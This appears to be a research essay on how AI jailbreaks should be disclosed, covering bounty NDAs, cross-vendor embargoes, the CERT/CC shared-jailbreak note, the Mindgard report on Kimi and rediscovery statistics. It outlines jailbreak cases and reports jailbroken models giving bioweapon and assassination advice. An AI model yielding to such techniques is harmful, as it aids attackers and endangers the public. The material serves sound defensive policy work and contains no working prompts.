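A general description of a jailbreak tends to help attackers more than a general description of a software flaw. A software advisory can name the faulty component and the type of error, and an attacker may still need days of skilled work to exploit it. Many jailbreaks can be explained in a sentence, so even describing the class can give away most of the technique. A general description gives away less when the jailbreak came from a long automated search, because an attacker would still have to do most of that search. Before publishing,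 the finder has to estimate how much the description alone would help an attacker.

Knowing only that a jailbreak exists can help attackers a little, because they learn that the search is worth the effort. They learn more from hearing that a particular model has a universal jailbreak for biology than from hearing that a jailbreak exists somewhere. The more general news adds almost nothing, since Anthropic already says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

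Business customers are easy to overlook because they can't repair the model. But a company whose support agent can issue refunds could lower the limit on them for a few weeks if it knew that the safeguards were weaker than advertised. An example from Cattell and colleagues supports telling such customers. In it, someone discovers that a supposedly unbiased model treats one group unfairly. The vendor deserves a chance to correct the model, but users and members of the group also need to know, so that they can change how they use it in the meantime.

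Telling governments about a jailbreak is more awkward for developers. In June 2026, just after the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak report, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. A developer that expects a report to get its product shut down has a reason to argue about severity first and notify later, unless officials say in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead them to act.

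### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company to fix it can endanger the others' users by announcing the fix. Suppose one developer blocks a technique in five days and then publishes an account of it. If a rival first learns of the technique from that account and needs 30 days to block it, the rival's model stays exposed for 30 days after the technique becomes public. The companies can avoid this by agreeing on one publication date, but then more people have to keep the secret. If each of eight companies has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 34% (1 − 0.95^8).

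A single developer is badly placed to organise disclosure across companies. It may not know which other models have the weakness, and its rivals may suspect its motives when it tells them that their safeguards don't work. The person who found the jailbreak may have no contacts at most of the companies. A coordinator with no product of its own can send them all the same report and choose the disclosure date.

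In April 2025, two jailbreaks reported by different people affected several companies' AI services. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), lists eight affected services for one, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven for the other. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC took this as a sign that many popular systems share a weakness, and thought it raised the risk from jailbreaks that were "of low severity on their own".

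CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC's standard 45, while Meta had 38 and X had 17. A common publication date protects users only if every vendor is told early enough to act before then. The public note outlines how each jailbreak works but contains no working prompt. Both jailbreaks are simple, so a skilled reader could probably have rebuilt them from the outline.

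A customer reading the note couldn't tell which services had changed. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only statement in the note is from DeepSeek. The note lists six other companies as having sent no statement, and it has no entry for Microsoft, although Microsoft's Copilot assistant is among the affected services. Some vendors may have replied privately or repaired their models without replying.

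DeepSeek's reply shows how software vocabulary can obscure whether a jailbreak worked. The company argued that no real information had leaked, because the model had made up the "internal parameters" and system prompt in the finder's example. It classed the report as a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The note records DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but lists it among the affected services a few paragraphs earlier. DeepSeek seems to have meant that the jailbreak was not a vulnerability in its product, which could be true even if the jailbreak worked.

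The note was still useful because it gave a shared weakness a public record outside the CVE list. Cattell and colleagues mention an earlier case in machine learning, a flaw that the security company Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detection system in 2019. The flaw received a note from CERT but no CVE identifier. So a finder whose report doesn't qualify for a CVE can still get help from a coordinator.

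### What bounty participants must keep secret

The person who finds a jailbreak may also have agreed not to tell anyone else. The non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered every prompt, model answer, finding and communication. OpenAI still required an NDA when it made the programme permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions or any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak.

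The terms of Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 are much looser. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders don't have to sign an NDA, can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected companies. Google's slogan for its approach is "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice and pays only people who give it time to fix the flaw before they publish, but it doesn't try to control what they publish afterwards. It also comments on drafts that researchers share.

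| Programme | When a finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology | Not while the NDA applies | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, biology | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | After coordinating the timing | Yes |
| Google, flaws in AI products | After reasonable notice and time for a fix | Google doesn't try to control this |

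Google allows publication, but its policy is less relevant to jailbreaks than the slogan suggests because its bounty doesn't cover them. Someone who publishes a Gemini jailbreak early has no reward to lose. The companies that do pay for dangerous jailbreaks require the people who report them to keep them secret. Anthropic's cyber channel, like Google's bounty, offers no payment for jailbreaks.

#### Reasons for secrecy

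People who favor open disclosure usually assume that those at risk can act on what they learn. Anthropic endorses this reasoning for ordinary software flaws, arguing that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. A hospital that reads about a flaw in its database can install the patch, but it can't retrain someone else's language model, and no software update can protect people from a pathogen. Publishing a biology jailbreak therefore helps attackers without giving most potential victims a way to protect themselves.

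Persistence also gives developers a reason to keep jailbreaks secret even after fixing them, which is the part of Anthropic's terms that looks hardest to defend. If a fix blocks only the reported wording, anyone who reads about the old jailbreak has a good starting point for a new one. Software vendors face a similar risk when they publish an incomplete patch. But they can usually inspect the code to see what the patch missed, while AI developers can't inspect a model that way to find which variants still work.

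The test questions need protection because, if participants published them, attackers would learn which steps towards a weapon the developers consider most useful. The developers would then have to write new questions, and could no longer directly compare results between models.

#### Reasons against it

None of these reasons justifies hiding a jailbreak from another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the biology programmes' NDAs don't clearly allow a finder to report a jailbreak to a second vendor. This matters most for the jailbreaks that work on the most models. A rival's safety team could repair its own model without any risk to the public, and the first developer would lose only some control over who knows about its failure.

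Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think the current agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. A developer can announce that outside experts failed to break its model, but the experts can't describe what they found. OpenAI's rule covers "findings", which presumably include failed attempts, so a participant couldn't even say how hard they had tried. Developers do disclose some information. Anthropic's 2026 paper on its newer classifiers described two classes of attack on the earlier design and counted the serious jailbreaks testers had found, but Anthropic chose what to include and when to publish it.

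Strict terms may also drive away skilled people. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when they might not be paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a person who worked in the field but was reluctant to sign. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many good testers stay away. But many jailbreakers publish their findings on X, and some would presumably have gone to the developer first if they could have published later.

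Someone who wants money for a jailbreak but has no legitimate buyer could also sell it to criminals. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has given this as a reason to offer well-paid ways to report jailbreaks. This supports high rewards more than openness, since a bounty can pay well and still require secrecy.

One proposed compromise is an NDA that covers harmful answers and complete prompts but lets researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would make exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. This would keep the most dangerous material secret, though even a general description of a simple jailbreak might be dangerous. To address that, the agreement could let the developer object to particular details and have someone independent decide whether the objection is reasonable.

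### When the vendor doesn't reply

In July 2026, the security testing company Mindgard found that it could jailbreak two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with which it had no agreement. According to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relies on a BBC report, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi also volunteered suggestions on other harmful subjects. Mindgard believed that attackers could use K2.6 to run code on the computers hosting it and connect to the internet.

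Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. It published a blog post about its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It also began an internal review.

This illustrates why finders value the right to publish. Two private emails got no reply, but a question from a large news organisation did. As with Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI, the silence doesn't prove that nobody acted on the emails. But a fixed deadline prevents an unresponsive vendor from delaying publication forever.

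It is less clear how dangerous the advice was. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers didn't establish whether the information would work. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from attention. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests, but a model could refuse 99% of harmful requests typed in plainly and still answer nearly all of them after a jailbreak.

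Because Kimi's weights are open, a longer wait before disclosure could have done little for people running their own copies. The businesses among them would have to add protections themselves, so a private embargo with the developer does not help them, and they would have needed the warning even if Moonshot had fixed its service on the first day.

#### Not telling the vendor at all

Some researchers publish without contacting the developers. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested an automated attacker on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker held 15 conversations, one for each combination of model and harmful goal, and got past the safeguards in four, three of them on the first attempt. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the developers, reasoning that the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already well known and revealed no new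 technical vulnerability.

If every researcher reported every use of a familiar trick, developers would receive huge numbers of nearly identical reports. But a known class can still contain wordings that a developer hasn't seen. In tests of rapid repairs, one successful example per strategy was sometimes enough to train a classifier against much of a class. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers, which suggests that they contained something the published literature didn't. The developers could have used that information too, and sharing it would have taken one email to each of them.

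Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, but announced the release of the model that wrote the prompts. That model was unreliable and sometimes refused to attack or drifted away from its goal. Even so, anyone who obtained it could generate new prompts, so withholding the original ones would protect little once the model was public.

### An embargo without a complete fix

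An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the patch is ready. If nobody knows how to completely fix a class of jailbreaks, an embargo that lasts until there is a fix could go on forever. If the embargo ends as soon as the developer blocks the reported prompt, the technique may become public while it still works with small changes.

The benefit of secrecy also shrinks with time. If there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the same technique, the chance that one has found it is 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. Secrecy probably keeps the technique from most attackers early on, but after two years it may mainly keep it from customers and other developers. The real rate will vary widely, and could be much higher than 5% for a simple trick.

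A more workable embargo would release different details at different times. Government testers and all affected developers could get the full technique immediately. Customers could learn the class of jailbreak and the affected models once the developers had some protection in place, or after a fixed period, such as CERT/CC's 45 days, if they still had none. The exact prompts could stay secret for much longer, because customers and the public rarely need them.

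Even if developers can't remove the weakness, they can use such an embargo to train a classifier on the known examples, watch for accounts that use the technique, and temporarily limit access to the most dangerous capabilities. The finder could spend the last week or two trying to get around the repair. CISA's advice to let researchers check a patch is particularly valuable here, since the finder probably knows better than anyone which variants to try.

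The same class of jailbreak may be more dangerous in the next model, and by then nobody can withdraw a published description. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing techniques that are likely to last, and to tell other developers about them early, because their next models may have the same weakness.

### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Cattell and colleagues propose a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would first extend their model cards, the documents that describe a model's purpose and limitations, to give outsiders a standard for judging its behaviour. The scope could expand when people commonly used a model in ways the developer hadn't foreseen. An automated process would help people report and reproduce flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A public list similar to CVE would record the flaws.

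The expanding scope is a sensible way to stop developers from excluding a problem by not mentioning it. If thousands of people use a general chatbot for medical advice, its developer couldn't dismiss a report about dangerous medical answers because the model card didn't mention medicine. The public list would be harder to apply to persistent jailbreaks, because two entries might describe the same weakness in different words. Google has already had this problem in its bounty. Each entry would probably have to describe a class of jailbreaks, with new variants added to the existing entry.

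Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes without waiting for a new institution. Besides narrower NDAs, they ask for reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. They also want developers to publish their rules for judging severity and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would include these decisions in published statistics. These changes address a complaint from Gleave's experience. He says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and alone decide when to update their safeguards.

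In the longer term, the two authors propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would:

- check who submitters are and accept their reports throughout the year;
- grade each jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists;
- notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo;
- help finders publish afterwards and pay them from a fund that the developers finance.

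The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. For persistent classes of jailbreak, the time to fix could mislead, because a developer that blocked one wording within a day would score well even if a variant worked the next morning. It would be more informative to retest each class after, say, 30 and 90 days and publish whether any variant still worked.

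A clearinghouse that stores working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. It could reduce this risk by keeping the most dangerous examples offline and deleting those it no longer needs. If it depends on developers for funding, it may hesitate to publish unflattering figures about them. It also couldn't force a company to fix anything, so it might have little influence over a developer that doesn't respond. It would still spare finders from negotiating separately with every company.

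The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and mitigations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it, since outsiders can't tell. The agreement doesn't give people who find jailbreaks independently a way to report them, and it doesn't protect companies that aren't members.

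FLARE-AI is open to more people. Researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released this open-source tool in July 2026. It makes reporting easier by sending reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, but developers still have to take part. The 2025 note on the two shared jailbreaks contains a statement from only one of the seven companies with entries, which isn't encouraging. FLARE-AI could improve on this if developers assign staff to receive its reports and agree in advance how quickly to answer.

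People who find jailbreaks also need protection from the companies they report to, because testing a model for harmful answers can violate the developer's usage policy. Many security programmes promise not to sue people who follow their rules, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not apply where the programme excludes jailbreaks. A developer could extend its promise to jailbreak testing by adding one sentence to its policy, even if it never intends to pay for jailbreak reports.

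### What the law requires

As Cattell and colleagues note, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, ahead of most of its other rules. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, and must also inform affected users.

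These duties apply only if the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's report doesn't trigger them by itself. Mindgard's emails, for example, would not have been enough on their own, because Mindgard was testing the models and not attacking anyone.

It is uncertain whether a jailbreak that criminals use would count under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a jailbreak that helps people attack computer systems might fit. A jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons fits less easily. The Act also covers products and the remote processing they depend on, so a phone app that relies on a developer's model may be covered even if a website offering the same model isn't. Somebody who jailbreaks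 an open model on their own computer owns that system, and so has the owner's permission.

Blocking the reported technique would probably count as a "mitigating" measure, so a manufacturer could send its final report while other variants in a persistent class of jailbreaks still worked.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets deadlines for the first report. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some kinds of serious harm to health, property or the environment. Companies that haven't signed the code must still report incidents under the Act.

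A jailbreak counts as a serious incident only once it contributes to serious harm, so a developer could receive a working jailbreak for biological weapons and have nothing to report under this rule. The code may still require the developer to tell the AI Office. Signatories give the office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. If the explanation relied on strong safeguards, a universal jailbreak that defeats them could undermine it. A minor jailbreak almost certainly wouldn't, and the developer is the first to judge which kind it has received.

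The US executive order of 2 June 2026 relies more on cooperation. It directs agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Section 2(d) provides for a clearinghouse where agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Anthropic's name for it, "cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", suggests that it mainly covers flaws in ordinary software. A flaw that someone found using a jailbroken model would presumably belong there, but it is much less clear that the jailbreak itself would. The promise to report jailbreaks is Anthropic's own commitment, and other developers don't have to match it.

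## What attackers do after disclosure or silence

When a developer publishes a jailbreak, attackers and defenders learn about it at the same time. Keeping it secret holds attackers back only until one finds it independently, and in the meantime other developers and customers can't prepare. To choose, a developer would want to know how soon attackers would find the technique anyway, and how much more they would use it once it was public. Researchers have studied both questions for software flaws, using records of thousands of bugs and millions of computers, but there is much less evidence about jailbreaks.

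### Disclosure deadlines with and without a patch

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a "social planner", a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest, decides how long to keep a new flaw secret. The vendor writes the patch and decides when to release it, but the length of the secret period affects how quickly the vendor works and how good the patch is.

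Vendors need some pressure because they pay for the patch, while their customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. A vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret can put the work off. A disclosure deadline gives it a reason to hurry, but if the patch isn't ready in time, attackers learn about a flaw that users can't yet fix.

Suppose a flaw causes an average of 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret, because a few attackers may already know about it, and 10 units a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor needs at least 60 days to write a patch, and takes 180 if nobody sets a deadline. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every user gets the patch on the day it comes out.

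| Policy | Days secret without a patch | Days public without a patch | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| 45-day deadline | 45 | 15 | 195 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| No deadline | 180 | 0 | 180 |

With these invented numbers, the best deadline is the shortest one the vendor can meet. A 45-day deadline does slightly more harm than no deadline, because it adds 150 units of harm from 15 days of public exposure and avoids only 135 days of secret exposure.

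This reasoning holds only if the vendor can end the danger by working harder. If nobody can write a complete patch, as with a persistent class of jailbreaks, the harm after publication continues at 10 units a day and the deadline only determines when that more dangerous period starts. Publication could still help by pushing the developer to add a partial safeguard. If a new classifier cut the harm from a public jailbreak to half a unit a day, publishing the jailbreak and adding the classifier would be safer than keeping the jailbreak secret without one. Adding the classifier while keeping the jailbreak secret would be safer still, but a developer under no pressure may never build it.

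Deadline pressure can also lead to a worse repair. The quickest response to a jailbreak report is usually to block the reported wording, so a developer with a short deadline may settle for that instance fix when a few more weeks of work would have produced a class fix.

The assumption that every user gets the patch at once is unrealistic for most software but fairly accurate for a hosted model. But AI developers may need more outside pressure than software vendors do, because many of the people at risk can't switch to a competitor.

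### How soon somebody else finds the same flaw

If attackers find a secret flaw at a constant rate r per year, the chance that at least one of them has found it within t years is

1 − e^(−rt),

where e is about 2.718. With r = 0.06, the chance is about 6% after one year, 26% after five years and 45% after ten.

To estimate r, researchers look for flaws that more than one person found independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

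The OpenSSL figure is unreliable because it comes from only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project kept incomplete records. The figure also leaves out Heartbleed, a flaw that was in OpenSSL's code for years before two groups found it within days of each other.

The results also depend on how researchers count duplicates. In an earlier version of the study, Herr and his co-authors included repeated reports of a flaw from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

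In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a private group that specialised in building these programs, which take advantage of flaws. All of the exploits targeted zero-days, flaws that had no public patch when the group began keeping them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stock.

| Flaws | Found by others within about three months | Found by others within a year | Three-year estimate from the formula |
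|---|---|---|---|
| Private stock of exploits | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% | 28% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% | 52% |

The last column assumes that the one-year rate continues, which is doubtful. Others found 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month. At that rate, they would have found about 58% within a year, but they found only 10.2%.

One likely explanation is that people find the easy flaws quickly and leave the hard ones. Herr and colleagues also point out that people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is available, so most later discoveries go unrecorded. A persistent jailbreak has no patch to stop people looking for it, so the chance that somebody has found it may keep rising long after the figures for software flaws level off.

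Neither study can count attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody. The rate for the private stock may also be low because of what the group was looking for. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits privately look for different flaws, with different methods, than people who report flaws publicly. Herr and his co-authors accept that the two studies addressed slightly different questions, but still find it hard to believe that the rate after 90 days is below 1%.

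The average is a poor guide to how long a particular exploit will stay secret. The private group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart compared different types of flaw, platform and exploit, and found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long or short life. They had sufficiently complete data on only 127 exploits, so they may have missed a real pattern.

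Their study was meant to inform the debate over whether governments should keep flaws secret for use in spying and warfare. They describe two arguments for secrecy. One is that fixing a flaw gives users little protection if the product has many others, because attackers can switch to another. The other is that if flaws are rare and hard to find, other people probably won't find the one a government keeps secret. The argument against secrecy is that even a small chance of discovery is too high if the resulting attack would be severe.

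These arguments apply to jailbreaks with one large difference. A government that keeps a software flaw secret hides it from the vendor, so nobody can repair it, but a developer can still work on a jailbreak that it and the finder keep secret from the public. Secrecy therefore does less harm with jailbreaks, as long as the developer uses the time to work on them.

Secret flaws can also become public through theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and one of the flaws the agency had kept secret later made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in one leak. Five flaws are far too few to estimate how often outsiders rediscover them, but the leak shows that a flaw can become public even if no outsider does. A developer's collection of working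 jailbreaks could also be stolen and released.

### Why jailbreaks may be easier to find

Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak by typing prompts, without reading code or building special tools. If ten times as many people search for a jailbreak as for a typical software flaw, and each searcher is as likely to succeed in either case, then r is ten times as high.

Attackers also need only one working variant from a class of jailbreaks. Suppose a class has 20 variants and attackers find each one at a rate of 0.06 a year. If the discoveries are independent, attackers find variants at a combined rate of 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 a year, and the chance that they find at least one within a year is about 70%, compared with 6% for a single variant. The true chance would be below 70% because somebody who finds one variant will often find others soon afterwards, so discoveries would cluster. But that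 person would probably end up with several variants.

There is some evidence from software that less serious flaws are easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that more than one person had independently reported 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity levels. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, the least harmful ones will be the hardest to keep secret.

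Other differences make jailbreaks harder for attackers to find or keep. Strong safeguards can raise the cost of searching for a jailbreak far above the $58 that FAR.AI needed for Grok 4.5. Developers also replace hosted models regularly, which may break a technique that nobody has reported. An attacker who uses a jailbreak on a hosted model sends it to the developer, whereas a software exploit usually runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor may never see it.

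The 5% monthly chance of discovery in the earlier embargo example corresponds to an r of about 0.62 a year, roughly ten times the rate for the private stock of exploits. That rate seems plausible for a simple trick, but probably too high for a technique that took a long automated search to find. Developers could estimate r better by counting how often unconnected people report the same technique, though they would first have to solve Google's problem of deciding which jailbreaks are duplicates.

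### What happened to attacks after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured how attackers used software flaws before and after the flaws became public. They used data from the antivirus company Symantec, where Bilge worked and Dumitras had previously worked. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched a record of files downloaded to 11 million computers to find when each one first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was public, somebody had been exploiting that flaw in secret.

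This method works because Symantec had recorded the files before anyone knew they were malicious. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

Attackers mostly used the secret flaws sparingly. For 15 of the 18, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The main exception was the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000-fold.

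Both disclosure and silence therefore carried risks. For most of a year, the victims of a typical secret attack had no patch, and their antivirus software couldn't recognise the exploit. Once the flaw was public, they could protect themselves, but far more attackers tried to use it.

The increase doesn't show how many attacks disclosure caused. Bilge and Dumitras studied only flaws that attackers were already exploiting and that later became public. Some may have become public because the attacks were spreading, and those attacks might have kept growing even if the flaws had stayed secret. Some of the new malicious files were probably repackaged copies of old ones, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt this could explain such a large increase.

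The data cover only Windows computers that had Symantec products and whose owners had agreed to share information. The method missed an average of eight known zero-days a year, including some that attackers exploited through websites. Records of downloads began in February 2008, so some attacks may have started earlier than recorded.

Disclosure can also increase attempted attacks far more than successful ones, if the targets can defend themselves. Suppose attackers use a secret flaw to break into 500 organisations, then try it on 50,000 others after it is disclosed. If 99% of those have installed a patch, the attackers break into 500 more, but if there is no patch, they could break into all 50,000.

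For a persistent class of jailbreaks, the equivalent of the 99% is the proportion of attempts that the developer blocks. A good class fix might keep that proportion high even after thousands of people learn the technique. With only an instance fix, it could fall within days as people share reworded versions.

### How quickly attackers react

Attackers need time to turn a description of a software flaw into a working attack. The private group in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to build an exploit, although nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less. A typical criminal might need longer, because the group was skilled and chose which flaws to work on. But a public announcement that identifies the faulty code can save attackers some of the work.

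In Symantec's data for 2008 to 2011, 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited were under attack within 30 days of disclosure. DeepStrike, a security testing company, describes a faster recent case, a flaw called Copy Fail that had a patch in April 2026. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, days after somebody published a working exploit. The attacks had begun by then, and probably earlier, because CISA needs time to learn about them. One case can't show how quickly attackers usually react in 2026.

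According to DeepStrike, Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. The rise may mean that attackers are finding more flaws before vendors fix them, but investigators may also have become better at detecting such attacks.

Some attackers may be active before a vendor announces a flaw. Over 103 days, GreyNoise, a security company that monitors internet traffic, recorded 104 surges of activity aimed at the products of 18 network equipment makers. After 68 of the surges, a flaw in the same maker's products became public, a median of 11 days later. GreyNoise saw eight surges aimed at Cisco products before Cisco announced one flaw of maximum severity. The first came 39 days before the announcement.

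Large equipment makers announce flaws so often that some surges would precede an announcement by coincidence. GreyNoise reports that its statistical tests rule out coincidence for the overall pattern. Even so, the people behind a surge may not have known about the flaw announced afterward. They could have been looking for any exposed equipment from that maker, or testing several possible weaknesses.

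A developer that receives a jailbreak report can search past conversations for the technique to check whether attackers already know it. If several unconnected accounts have been using it for weeks, keeping it secret protects very little, and the case for warning other developers and customers is stronger. If nobody has used it, the developer has more reason to keep it quiet while working on a fix.

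Attackers can react to a published jailbreak even faster than to a software flaw, because anyone can copy a working prompt and use it within a minute. If only a general description is public, attackers have to experiment first, which gives the developer some time to notice them.

### AI-assisted discovery and embargoes

AI tools are making it harder to keep software flaws secret. The subject came up in April 2026 on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software security. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote as a coordinator of vulnerability reports for several large projects, which keep a flaw secret for at most 90 days.

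Researchers using language models were sending the projects so many reports that the staff could barely cope. Trying to handle them all in private led to mistakes, and more embargoes broke by accident before the software's distributors had enough warning. Overworked developers were also using public AI services to write the fixes, which gave those services details of flaws that were still secret. Stanley worried that the providers might train new models on these details and that the models might then reveal them to other users.

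He was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw in a language model, anyone else easily could, and to give up on keeping such flaws secret. Handling reports in public would also let more volunteers help with the fixes.

Dahlman (2026), replying on the same list, argued that the more computing it takes to find a flaw, the harder it is for others to find. If a small model on a home computer can find it, other people probably will too. If Anthropic had to spend tens of thousands of dollars on computing, the flaw will probably stay secret longer. Dahlman also thought that abandoning embargoes would slow maintainers down by repeatedly interrupting their other work. AI has made flaws cheaper to find, but in his view it hasn't made them equally easy to fix.

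Stanley also heard from colleagues who favoured keeping embargoes. They pointed out that some business contracts forbid AI providers to learn from customers' data, and that new information takes about six months to reach a public model. That is longer than the 90-day maximum, so the flaw should be public before any model could reveal it. They also noted that using AI to look for flaws is still slow and expensive. Stanley kept his approach of avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary and being careful with shared AI services.

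The six-month delay is less reassuring for persistent jailbreaks. If a developer wants to keep a technique secret for two years, a leaked description could enter another company's training data well before then. Stanley also doubted that the delay would stay at six months.

Dahlman's test of how much the search cost seems useful for jailbreaks too. It fits a result in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which mathematically models a contest between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In the model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, the update saves the hacker that expense by revealing a flaw to use against people who haven't installed it.

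By this reasoning, hiding a jailbreak that anyone could find for $58 would achieve little, but hiding one that costs thousands of dollars to find could deter many attackers. But the model assumes that the vendor has an update to release, so it is less relevant to a jailbreak that nobody can fix.

The cost of finding a secret jailbreak can also fall while the jailbreak is still useful. If the price of an automated search halved every year, a technique that costs $16,000 to find today would cost $2,000 in three years. A decision to keep a jailbreak secret therefore needs a review date, particularly if the developer expects that class of jailbreak to work on future models.

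### Evidence that attackers use jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training its members to jailbreak AI models for help with repairing weapons, designing new explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the use of jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals.

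These reports show an intention to misuse AI, but they don't establish how much the models helped. A group can train its members in a technique that rarely works, or get answers that are wrong or that it already knew. A group willing to use a biological weapon may also be unable to make one. To tell whether a jailbreak increased the harm, an investigator would need to know what the attackers asked, what the model answered and whether they acted on the answer.

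The Boko Haram report suggests that jailbreaks are not used only by hobbyists and researchers. If the group can teach jailbreaking to its members, at least some of the techniques must be simple enough to teach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't identify where the group learned them, but it could have been from public posts, from other criminals or by experimenting.

A fall in jailbreak attempts on one company's service doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are using AI to do harm, because some may have switched to open models that don't refuse harmful requests. If the company's model is more capable than the open ones, forcing people to switch still does some good.

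### Whether publication caused the misuse

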